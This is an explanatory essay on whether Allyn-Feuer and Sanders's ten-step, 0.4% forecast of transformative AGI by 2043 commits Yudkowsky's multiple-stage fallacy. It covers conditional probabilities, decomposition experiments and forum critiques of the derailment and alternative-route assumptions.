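# The multiple-stage fallacy objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's under-1% forecast of transformative AGI by 2043

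## What does the forecast say, and what is the multiple-stage fallacy?

The multiple-stage fallacy is a way of making an outcome look improbable by listing many stages on the way to it, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and reasoning under uncertainty, named it in a 2016 Facebook post. Seven years later, critics applied the name to a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the whole range of human work. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to get 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They knew of the objection and claim to have avoided the fallacy.

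### The contest and the ten steps

The paper was an entry in a competition that Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, opened in March 2023. The funder wanted essays that might change its mind about either how likely AGI is by 1 January 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe is if AGI arrives by 2070. Six essays shared $225,000 in prizes. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defined AGI as AI that people can train "quickly and affordably" to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about what a human costs, or less. The contest drew 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

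Open Philanthropy also reported that its judges' own estimates for the 2043 question ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The paper's 0.4% forecast is about one twenty-fifth of the lowest estimate.

Part of the gap comes from how strictly Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the definition. They call what it describes transformative AGI and stress that very large advances in AI would fall short of it. A system that outdoes every human but costs far more to run does not qualify, and neither does a cheap system that is brilliant at some jobs and useless at others. Their list therefore includes running costs, robots, chip factories and power stations as well as software. It also includes five developments that could delay the whole project, which they call derailments. Each probability in the table is meant to be conditional on the steps above it.

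| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% | 1.06% |
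| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps alone multiply to 1.06%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would give transformative AGI by 2043 about a 1% chance even in a world with no wars, pandemics, depressions or regulators. The five derailment steps multiply to about 38%, which cuts that chance by a little under two thirds. The step on running costs makes the largest single reduction. Setting it to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the final answer to 2.5%.

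### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The rule behind the table is elementary. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The second factor is the chance of B in a world where A has happened. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%, but B has 90% when A happens and 10% when it does not. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Someone who multiplies the two unconditional figures gets 25%, which is badly wrong. Longer lists work the same way, with each new factor conditional on everything before it:

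P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and so on.

This is known as the chain rule, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. Some readers of the forecast objected that probabilities can be multiplied only when the events are independent, and that cheap AI and a boom in chip production are clearly correlated. The objection is right about unconditional probabilities, but conditional probabilities already account for the correlation. If cheap AI makes a chip boom more likely, the 46% should be higher than the probability someone would give without knowing the cost of AI.

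So the arithmetic of the table is safe. What can go wrong is the numbers that go into it, and the list itself.

### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the gathering of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%, and Silver's published figure was 2%.

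By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages and two remained. Silver's numbers gave him a 25% chance of passing both. The chance was 74% on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Yudkowsky split that into roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. He objected to the 50% Silver had given each of these last two stages. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of summer 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of the field. He did not object to a low starting figure, since Trump's rise surprised many people.

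Raising the combined probability of the last two stages from 25% to 74%, while leaving the first four at 50% each, raises Silver's forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. That threefold error is worth correcting, but most of the pessimism came from the early stages. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Silver, because the right conditional probability in August 2015 was an average over all the ways Trump might have survived until March, including narrow escapes, whereas the market prices reflected only the way he actually did.

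*Did data journalism lose*, a post on a Princeton University election site, instead attributes the failure to bias in the analysis. Its author thought that an attentive observer could have seen Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that Silver's site had committed itself to the wrong theory. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", a line quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. None of this settles whether the six-stage format caused the mistake or was only a neat way of presenting it.

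### Yudkowsky's three errors

Yudkowsky's first criticism is that people multiply the probabilities they would give each stage today, when they should use each stage's probability conditional on every earlier stage having succeeded.

If a burglar has a 90% chance of picking each of a safe's ten locks, and the locks are independent, the chance of opening the safe is 0.9^10, or about 35%. People tend to guess higher, and psychologists usually count that as a mistake. Tim van Gelder, writing about Yudkowsky's post, suggested that the higher guess may be reasonable. Anyone who watches a burglar open nine locks concludes that the burglar is very good and expects the tenth to open as well.

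To illustrate his point with numbers, suppose the safe has ten locks, and that 80% of burglars can open any lock while the other 20% open each lock half the time. Judged in advance, the chance of opening any single lock is 90%. But once the first lock has opened, the chance for the second is 94%. If that opens too, the chance for the third is 97%, and the last few are close to certain if all the earlier ones have opened. The chance of opening the whole safe is therefore about 80%. Someone who multiplies ten 90% estimates together gets about 35%, less than half the correct figure, even though 90% is right for each lock taken alone.

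Yudkowsky thinks that knowing the rule does not fully protect forecasters, because people change their minds far less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. A forecaster asked to suppose that Trump has won the first four stages will raise the probability for the fifth only a little. If they had actually watched him win those stages, they would abandon much of what they had believed about the race.

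Another error is to treat every listed stage as necessary when the outcome could be reached by another route. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case, though he said he had often seen it elsewhere. The chain rule correctly gives the probability of the listed path, but the probability of the outcome is that figure plus the probability of getting there some other way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised an objection of this kind in the forum thread *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, arguing that automated research could itself bring about the automation of physical work.

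Finally, people tend towards middling probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on a single step can never give a ten-step outcome more than 11%, however likely it is. To report 50%, the steps have to average 93%. Yudkowsky thought this especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence, because 90% followed by 80% sounds rash to them, even though those were roughly the right numbers for Trump. Splitting a step makes the problem worse. A 60% step can become two 77% steps without changing the combined probability, but someone who assigns 60% to each half lowers it to 36%. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

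Three of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten step probabilities are 90% or more, but all three are for derailment steps. The five steps that lower the forecast most average about 40%. They also write that a forecast above 10% would require step probabilities that feel "unreasonably high". That may be a correct reading of the evidence on each step, but someone committing the multiple-stage fallacy would feel the same way.

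The geometric mean of the forecast's ten probabilities (the single value that gives the same product when used ten times) is about 58%. A geometric mean of about 79% would give 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. Raising every number by a tenth of itself, so that 60% becomes 66%, and capping the 95% at 100% would multiply the forecast by about two and a half, from 0.4% to 0.99%, just under the 1% in the paper's title. Reaching 10% is harder than the averages suggest, because a step at 95% has almost no room to rise. If the derailment steps stayed as they are, the first five would need a geometric mean of 77% instead of 40%.

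Eight days after the paper, AronT, a user of the forum LessWrong, made the strongest general version of the charge in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023). AronT claimed that breaking an event into stages systematically produces estimates that are too low, even when the probabilities are conditional. AronT was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's second example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy, and Kaufman responded to the criticism.

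Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered each charge. He said his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original post had explained. For instance, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business covered only worlds in which society had not collapsed first. He saw one main path to revival and thought the alternatives were much less likely. He put physical revival, without scanning the brain and running it on a computer, below 0.1%. In response to the charge of motivated scepticism, he said that he had wanted cryonics to work, had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

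Kaufman admitted that his first version included so many "other" categories that they alone came to a 75% chance of failure, which he later fixed. He also accepted that it is very hard to imagine being in a world where several unlikely things have already gone right, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The person who reposted Yudkowsky's text on the Effective Altruism Forum pursued this second point. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, something must explain it, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful, and revival technology would then seem more likely too. With some thirty separate probabilities, nobody could trace every such connection.

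Kaufman argued more broadly that two examples are very few to base a fallacy on, and that nobody can yet score one of them, his own estimate about cryonics. He made the same complaint in 2023, in a comment under Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper, where he called it "very premature" to treat the idea as established. People discussing his 2016 reply had found only a few more uses of the method, including another cryonics estimate, by the economist Robin Hanson, and some work by forecasters in the Good Judgment project.

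Kaufman offered conversion funnels as evidence that the method works. To estimate how many visitors to its website will buy something, a business estimates the share who get through each step and multiplies. Kaufman wrote that the results are not perfect but are better than guessing the overall rate directly. This is a fair example of the chain rule, but it is weaker support for forecasts like the AGI paper's. A business can count how many of the people who reached the checkout went on to pay, so its figures are conditional from the start and based on observation. There are no comparable observations of how often enough chip factories are built once AGI algorithms have been invented.

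Others on LessWrong have put the defence more bluntly, arguing that using the chain rule cannot be a fallacy because it is a theorem. That is right, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's list of errors. But he also wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and did not recommend it to anyone. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs the difference between identifying errors in how people use the method and advising against the method altogether. To show that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders went wrong, a critic has to find a probability that is too low or a route that is missing, because the number of stages alone does not establish an error.

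### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Whether people estimate a quantity better by breaking it into parts is partly an empirical question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate ten quantities, from the number of US presidents to the world's annual wheat harvest. Some answered directly, while others estimated components that were then multiplied to give the answer. The researchers scored each answer by how many times too large or too small it was.

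For six large and uncertain quantities, splitting the estimate usually helped, sometimes by a lot. For the number of car accidents per year, it cut the error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median gain of about fourfold. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, including the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, where it raised the error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

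Splitting the AGI forecast into stages helps if the stages are easier to judge than the whole and their errors are not all in the same direction. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The errors Yudkowsky describes all make the probabilities too low, and if ten probabilities are each 20% too low, their product is about a ninth of what it should be.

One result for probabilities, rather than quantities, is more encouraging. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) gave graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments. The students estimated some probabilities directly. For others, they gave probabilities conditional on a related event, and a formula combined them. The conditional method's estimates were more accurate and varied less when the students repeated the task. Such methods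 normally add up two branches, one where the related event is true and one where it is false. A ten-step product includes only the branch where every step succeeds, so it misses any route to the outcome that bypasses a listed step.

Other research points the other way from Yudkowsky. When people are asked directly for the chance that two things both happen, they usually overestimate it. The famous example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. (Yudkowsky first called his own idea the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because he saw people invoking Linda to make any conclusion look unlikely.) Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students in Basel watch marbles being drawn from boxes and then estimate the chances of various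 draws. On average, the estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for a single box and 17 or 18 points too high for a pair. In a second experiment, with 41 students, those who could see their own single-box estimates on the screen were more accurate, overshooting by 8 points compared with 20 for those working from memory. Van Gelder's explanation does not apply here, since the boxes were independent.

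In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) asked 39 people recruited online about 16 pairs of real possibilities, which are closer to geopolitical forecasting than marbles are. On average, participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would open its borders to everyone, 46% that it would make English its official language, and 26% that it would do both. The last figure is too high, because doing both cannot be likelier than opening the borders. Estimates broke the rules of probability in this or a related way on 56% of trials. The rate was 62% when people judged the pair first and 51% when they had already judged each event separately. Many seemed to be averaging their estimates for the two events.

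On another 28% of trials, the participants roughly multiplied their two estimates. This was also wrong, because Khemlani and colleagues had chosen pairs in which one event made the other more or less likely. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities was therefore the first error Yudkowsky describes. The same people, on the same task, were liable to estimate too high by intuition and to ignore the connection between events when they calculated. It would be rash to judge the AGI forecast by either habit. The contest judges were estimating the probability of a single event and had not been asked to combine ten, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders at least set out to use conditional probabilities.

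These experiments barely test how well multiplied probabilities do on real yes-or-no forecasts over many steps and many years. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about the research usually cited in favour of splitting questions, much of which concerns quite different tasks. Its author thought a team of about four dedicated forecasters could run a small experiment to find out.

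## Are the ten probabilities really conditional on one another?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this question in the summary of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, where they ask whether their framework is fair and name two possible errors: overlooking other routes to the outcome and using unconditional probabilities. Both errors are on Yudkowsky's list. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they believe they have avoided both errors.

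As evidence that their numbers are conditional, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list the estimates that changed when they assumed a world on track for transformative AGI. In such a world, they expect industry to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today, and engineers to have invented very cheap and efficient chips. Their unconditional probabilities for both are substantially lower. They also expect natural pandemics to be less of a threat, but they think regulation, war and engineered pandemics are more likely to disrupt progress in that world than in an ordinary one.

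So conditioning does not always raise a forecast. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used unconditional risks of war and regulation, their forecast would have been higher than 0.4%. The list gives the direction of each change but not its size, and it does not mention robots, faster learning or depressions.

### Running costs and chip production

Early in the Effective Altruism Forum thread about the paper, a commenter objected that cheap AI and a boom in chip production are correlated. Sanders agreed that AI progress, running costs and manufacturing were "massively correlated", but said that the 46% estimate for chips and power already accounted for this and that the unconditional figure would be "much, much lower".

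That answers the point about arithmetic, though a conditional probability can still be too low. The correlation between these two steps also matters less than the commenter suggests. Even if cheap AI guaranteed enough chips and power, raising the 46% to 100%, the forecast would rise only to 0.87%.

Some evidence suggests that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders properly conditioned the estimate of chips needed on the running-cost step. Christiano pointed out that the number of chips the world needs depends on how much computing each AGI uses, and Sanders said the paper averages over a wide range of possible needs. If running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, the designs that need the most computing are mostly ruled out, so the average should shift towards AGIs that need fewer chips. Sanders seems to have made that shift. He told Christiano that cutting the estimated computing needs by a factor of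 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the running-cost step but would barely affect the later probabilities, because they were already estimated on the assumption that running costs had come down.

Another commenter found a less reassuring sign in the paper's imagined future chip, which is 100 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. The commenter said this was not far from the result of extending the existing trend, as measured by the research group Epoch, for two decades. If so, the chip the paper imagines for a world on track for transformative AGI is close to the one we would have predicted without assuming such a world.

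### What the derailment numbers assume

The table reads like a sequence in time, with five achievements followed by five disasters to avoid. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in the thread that the numbers do not fit this reading. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only about a 1% chance that all five achievements happen by 2043. If they do all happen, they probably happen just before the deadline, which leaves hardly any time for a derailment afterwards. Yet the paper puts the chance of derailment at 62%.

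Ngo considered the possible reply that the derailment steps assume only that the first five steps would have happened if nothing had gone badly wrong, so a pandemic in 2025 could count as a derailment. But he thought the paper did not apply this reading consistently, because its case for some derailments, such as engineered pandemics, relies on AGI already existing. In his view, the paper switched between ordering the steps by time and ordering them by logic, which made the forecast too low.

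Sanders replied that once the first five steps have happened, transformative AGI is already here and there is nothing left to derail. He expected a less capable or more expensive AGI to come well before the transformative kind, so a derailment could involve AGI and still come in time to cause a delay. He then restated the forecast as the product of two quantities:

P(transformative AGI by 2043) = P(on track if nothing derails it) × P(nothing derails it, given that it is on track).

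With the paper's figures, this is 1.06% × 38%. Suppose the world is on course for transformative AGI in 2041, but a war in 2033 delays AGI by three years. This world counts toward the 1.06% but not toward the 38% of such worlds that avoid derailment, as the chain rule requires. The restatement therefore answers Ngo's objection about timing, but it differs from the table's apparent meaning because the first five steps need not have happened when a derailment occurs.

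It also means that the first five probabilities must be estimated for a world free of severe disruption. Christiano had noticed that the argument for the 60% on algorithms relies heavily on how complicated projects go wrong in practice. That figure should account for ordinary delays, but any allowance for wars or economic collapse would count those risks twice. When Christiano guessed that the early steps were meant to assume that "nothing weird happens in the world", Sanders replied "Bingo" and said that he and Allyn-Feuer had not taken the time to spell this out.

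The odds of derailment also depend on how hard AGI is to build. Sanders explained that he and Allyn-Feuer put those odds fairly high because they expect transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, to come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would often push it past the deadline. If AGI is easier than they think, it will tend to arrive earlier and a similar delay will matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put their own numbers into the framework, but someone who raises the first five probabilities and leaves the derailment steps unchanged will get an answer that is too low.

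### War, regulation and depression

Much of the paper's discussion of war concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to TSMC, which by the authors' account made all advanced AI chips at the time. Ngo objected that this risk should shrink if the previous step, a massive expansion of chip production, has succeeded, because Taiwan would then probably matter far less. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said that he and Allyn-Feuer might have been too anchored to where factories were in 2023.

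Elsewhere in the thread, Sanders gave a partial defence. A commenter had pointed out that Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind TSMC, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung as its manufacturer. Sanders asked readers to imagine 2035, after an AGI boom has filled the world with chip factories. Nvidia might by then be using most of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's, so it would have no replacement if it lost TSMC. He thought the loss would delay AGI by a few years, with perhaps an even chance of pushing a late arrival past 2043.

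This scenario does assume a chip boom, but it accounts for only one of the boom's effects on the risk from war. A shortage of spare factories would make Taiwan's lost output harder to replace. Building factories elsewhere would also make the loss smaller, as Ngo argued. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% in a world on track for transformative AGI, so a 30% chance of derailment implies that about three in four such wars would delay AGI past 2043. That is hard to defend if a large share of the world's chips is made outside Taiwan. Halving the derailment risk from war would raise the forecast from 0.40% to 0.49%.

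Ngo's argument about regulation was similar. Heavy regulation would slow both algorithms and hardware, so if both have advanced quickly, there has probably not been much of it. This argument works if the first five steps have happened. But in Sanders's restatement, the steps are only what would happen without regulation, and fast progress up to 2030 could provoke a crackdown in 2031. Ngo later wrote that he did not necessarily disagree with the 70% probability of avoiding derailment by regulation.

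The probability of a severe depression is the clearest example of an estimate that conditioning hardly seems to have changed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 0.5% per year in a world on track for transformative AGI, or about 10% over 20 years. A commenter complained that this was just a historical base rate, and argued that a severe depression should be much less likely than in the past if AI could already do a fifth of the tasks that people did in 2022.

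Sanders answered that nobody can assume the benefits of transformative AGI while asking whether the world will reach it. The paper assumes only forerunners of transformative AGI, such as better narrow AI or an AGI that is expensive to run. This is the right principle, but those forerunners would also affect the economy, and Sanders agreed that useful systems would speed up progress by 2030 and 2035. The commenter added that patents, scientific papers and the size of AI models had shown no obvious slowdown after earlier financial crises. The paper's 95% chance of avoiding derailment by a depression implies that about half of depressions would derail transformative AGI. The commenter suggested one in ten, which would raise the 95% to 99% and the final forecast from 0.40% to 0.42%.

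Another reader doubted that the derailments were independent, since the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were connected. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent, and said he and Allyn-Feuer had tried to estimate each risk assuming that the others did not occur. If disasters cluster, they derail fewer worlds in total, so the combined risk falls. In the extreme case, every other derailment would happen only in worlds that a war or regulation had already derailed. The combined chance of avoiding them all would then be 70% instead of 38%, and the forecast would be 0.74%.

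The criticisms of the derailment steps are the most specific in the thread, and the one about Taiwan is largely right. But these steps together cut the forecast by a factor of less than three, so even removing them entirely would leave it far below the contest judges' estimates. Ngo himself wrote that derailment was not the key disagreement.

### Self-driving cars as evidence

Christiano raised a problem with the earlier steps, which affect the result much more. Sanders had supported the 40% for AGIs learning faster than humans by arguing that self-driving cars, despite billions of dollars of investment, were learning to drive more slowly than teenagers do. Christiano replied that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already had two other explanations for this. They believed that existing algorithms were not good enough for AGI, and their estimates of computing needs implied that existing computers were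 far too weak to learn driving even with human-level algorithms. Either would explain the cars' slow progress, so he asked how it could also be evidence of a third obstacle.

Suppose that a car needs good algorithms, enough computing power and a fast way of learning from experience to learn to drive. If the first two are missing, self-driving cars will struggle whether or not the third is available, so their struggles are no evidence about the third. The 40% for fast learning is supposed to assume that the algorithms already exist, so evidence from a world without them should have little effect on it.

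In the authors' defence, Sanders also identified a visible cause of the self-driving cars' struggles. Simulations of traffic are imperfect and mistakes on real roads can have serious consequences, so companies have to run large fleets with human supervision to collect data. A program that plays Go can practise against itself millions of times because a computer can represent the whole game and work out who won, but there is no such shortcut for learning to teach children to swim. This is direct evidence of a bottleneck in learning, even if other bottlenecks exist too.

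Christiano thought the difficulty came mostly from not having algorithms that learn as humans do. A teenager needs far less feedback than a self-driving car, so an algorithm as good as the teenager's would need fewer fleets and supervisors, which makes the 40% look low. Sanders had also defined the previous step as finding algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute", so success at that step would already provide some of what the learning step requires. The main remaining constraint is the time available to train the algorithms, which depends on when they appear. Sanders noted that AGI developed in 2038 would have only about four years to learn everything, so the 40% has to be an average over early and late arrivals.

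Christiano also used self-driving cars to challenge the estimate of running costs. He read the paper as giving less than a 15% chance that software by 2043 will match a human brain using 10^17 calculations per second. If driving uses about a tenth of the brain, software should need about 10^16 to drive. Existing self-driving cars used about 10^14, so he argued that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders should be astonished if those cars worked at all. Sanders called this an "excellent argument" and said that perhaps they should update, though he was reluctant to. The cars still learned slowly and coped badly with snow, unfamiliar signs and crowded car parks, and he thought that overcoming these limits might need vastly more computing.

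Raising the learning step from 40% to 70% would lift the forecast to 0.70%, more than any of the corrections to war or depression. Setting it to 100% would give 1.0%.

### How far correlation alone can raise the forecast

Ngo suspected that the connections extended well beyond one pair of steps. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper AI and better robots all looked to him like "different facets of a single underlying trend", with chip and power production both contributing to the trend and benefiting from it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who think a set of steps is fully correlated, so that they succeed or fail together, to keep only the probability of the least likely step and set the rest to 100%.

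The advice follows from a general rule. Several events can never all happen more often than the rarest of them does:

P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C).

If the first five steps were fully correlated, their joint probability would rise from 1.06% to its upper limit of 16%, the probability of the least likely step, the fall in running costs. Multiplying this by the 38% for the derailment steps gives about 6%, which is fifteen times the published forecast but still below the judges' lowest estimate of about 10%.

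If transformative AGI were that likely, it would also tend to arrive earlier, and by Sanders's reasoning the derailments would do less harm. Halving each of the five derailment risks raises the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to 64%, and the result to about 10%.

Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, so suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance that AGI is relatively easy. In that case, the five steps have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 70%, 95% and 90%. Otherwise, their probabilities are low enough that each step's overall probability matches the paper's. All five steps then succeed about 10% of the time, or 4% after including the original derailment steps. If the published numbers were unconditional, uncertainty about one fact, how hard AGI is, could make the forecast roughly ten times too low.

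Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If the 46% for chips already assumes that those steps have succeeded, raising it to 100% because the steps are correlated counts the correlation twice. The correct upper limit would come from the unconditional probabilities, some of which are lower than the published ones. If the unconditional probability for chips were 10%, for example, the joint probability could not exceed 10%, however strong the correlation. The 6% comes from treating the published numbers as unconditional and assuming the strongest possible correlation among the first five steps, so it is not a corrected forecast.

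Critics cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the probabilities are really conditional. In a later discussion on the same forum, one user objected to the accusation of fallacy because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had explicitly called their probabilities conditional, and critics could not know whether the two had failed to imagine a world where the conditions held or had different views about it. Another user replied that calling numbers conditional does not make them so, and thought that 40% for faster learning and 16% for running costs would be more reasonable as unconditional figures. This reply argues that the two numbers are too low, which requires evidence about learning and running costs.

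### The forecast for 2100

The same framework gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. Sanders also made a quick guess of 3% by 2053, saying that ten more years to build factories, collect data and recover from setbacks would be a huge advantage.

The 41% forecast for 2100 shows that a ten-step list doesn't always give a tiny answer. Its ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 91%, compared with 58% for 2043, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are evidently willing to give high probabilities when they think there is enough time. The 2100 forecast also limits how far the 2043 forecast could have been lowered by a bias that shrank all twenty probabilities by the same proportion. If each were 20% too low, the corrected chance for 2100 would be more than 100%. The largest such bias possible would have lowered the 2043 forecast only from about 1% to 0.4%.

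But a bias need not be equally strong in both forecasts. A failure to imagine rapid progress would probably distort the forecast for 2043 more than the one for 2100, because a three-year delay can sharply lower the first probability and barely change the second. Even an equally strong bias can be hard to see in the later forecast. Suppose the odds on every step should be doubled, so that 40% becomes 57% and 90% becomes 95%. The forecast for 2043 would rise about eightfold, from 0.4% to 3.3%. The forecast for 2100 would rise from 41% to about 63%, assuming its ten steps are equally likely. Both 41% and 63% are believable for 2100, so checking that forecast would not expose the error.

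## Does the list leave out other routes to the same result?

Even when all ten probabilities are properly conditional, their product is too low if transformative AGI can arrive without every step on the list. Christiano thought the case was needlessly conjunctive, meaning it required too many separate successes. An unusually good result in one area can make up for a poor one in another, so he wanted forecasters to add up the progress across areas and ask whether the total is enough.

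### Adding and multiplying

Christiano's example used the normal distribution, or bell curve. Take five independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Each has a 50% chance of being above zero, so the chance that all five are above zero is

(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

The sum of the five draws has a 50% chance of being above zero. In fifteen out of sixteen cases where it is, at least one draw is negative. That share is larger with a harder target. All five draws exceed 1 about once in 10,000 tries, but their sum exceeds 5 more than once in a hundred.

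Sanders replied that the forecast multiplies conditional probabilities, not unconditional ones. Christiano correctly answered that this made no difference. The draws are independent, so the fifth has a 50% chance of being positive whatever the first four were. The product of the conditional probabilities is still 1/32, which is the correct chance that all five are positive, but the sum can be positive even if some of the draws are negative.

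How well the example fits the forecast depends on which kinds of progress can replace one another. Better software and cheaper hardware are the clearest case, since both reduce running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the cost of running an AGI that needs as much computing as a human brain must fall about 100,000-fold from its 2023 level. This could come from software that needs a thousandth of the computing and hardware that is 100 times cheaper to use, or from a 10,000-fold saving in software and a tenfold saving in hardware.

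The running-cost step in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* already allows for different combinations of hardware improvement and computing needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread AGI's computing needs evenly over ten levels, from a tiny fraction of a human brain to many thousands of brains. They give hardware a 48% chance of improving at least 100-fold. They then add up the probabilities of every combination that costs less than $25 an hour and get 16%. If they had required both a 100-fold hardware improvement and an AGI that needs at most a thousandth of a brain, they would have got 9.6% (48% times 20%). Most of the difference comes from worlds where extremely efficient AGI needs only a tenfold improvement in hardware.

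After reading further, Christiano added a note calling his criticism of the running-cost step "unfair", because the paper did cover the possibility that AGI would be far more efficient than the brain, and this possibility was central to its result.

The step on chips and power is also an average, as Sanders told Christiano. It gives equal weight to seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to over a billion. The chance of meeting the need is 98% at each of the two lowest levels and below 1% at each of the two highest, and the average across all seven is 46%. Christiano's example therefore describes these two steps poorly, but he had also objected to how the steps fit together.

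### Trading algorithms for computing power

Christiano asked what the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for learning measure if the running-cost step already covers efficient software. He guessed that the methods of 2013 could do more or less anything the methods of 2023 could, given far more computing power and some fiddling. On that view, better algorithms just reduce the computing power AGI needs, and there is no single moment when researchers "have the algorithms" for it.

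Another commenter took this idea to an extreme and imagined training a huge model with about 10^50 operations, a physically impossible amount, to predict all the data humans have ever produced and to play every computer game. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that training an AGI comparable to a human would take 10^30 to 10^35 operations. The commenter gave the imagined training run a 50% chance of producing AGI with 2013 methods and about 80% with 2023 methods. Sanders put the chance of success on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. Nobody can run the experiment to settle the disagreement, and even if the commenter is right, that would not show that AGI will be affordable by 2043.

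Sanders's definition of the 60%, which includes "realistic amounts of time and compute", makes it the probability of a real event, but it may count some failures twice. The running-cost step puts 40% of its weight on AGIs that need more than ten brains' worth of computing. If "realistic" excludes these AGIs, then a world with nothing better already counts as a failure at the first step. Moving their weight to the six lower levels would raise the running-cost step's probability from 16% to 26% and the forecast from 0.40% to 0.67%.

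Robots raise the same issue. Christiano argued that the quality of robot needed depends on the quality of the AI controlling it. A sufficiently powerful AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a human-level one might need humanlike bodies. Sanders doubted that existing bodies could do most human jobs even with human-level AGI in control. He pointed out that many people would gladly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do it. This is good evidence about human-level control but weaker evidence about Christiano's case, since he explained that by "powerful" he meant more capable than a human.

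### Which steps are necessary?

One commenter thought that transformative AGI required neither faster-than-human learning nor a massive expansion of chip production. Sanders replied that neither was "100.0% guaranteed", so it helped to give each a probability. But an uncertain step may also be unnecessary, and multiplying by its probability is justified only if transformative AGI cannot happen without it.

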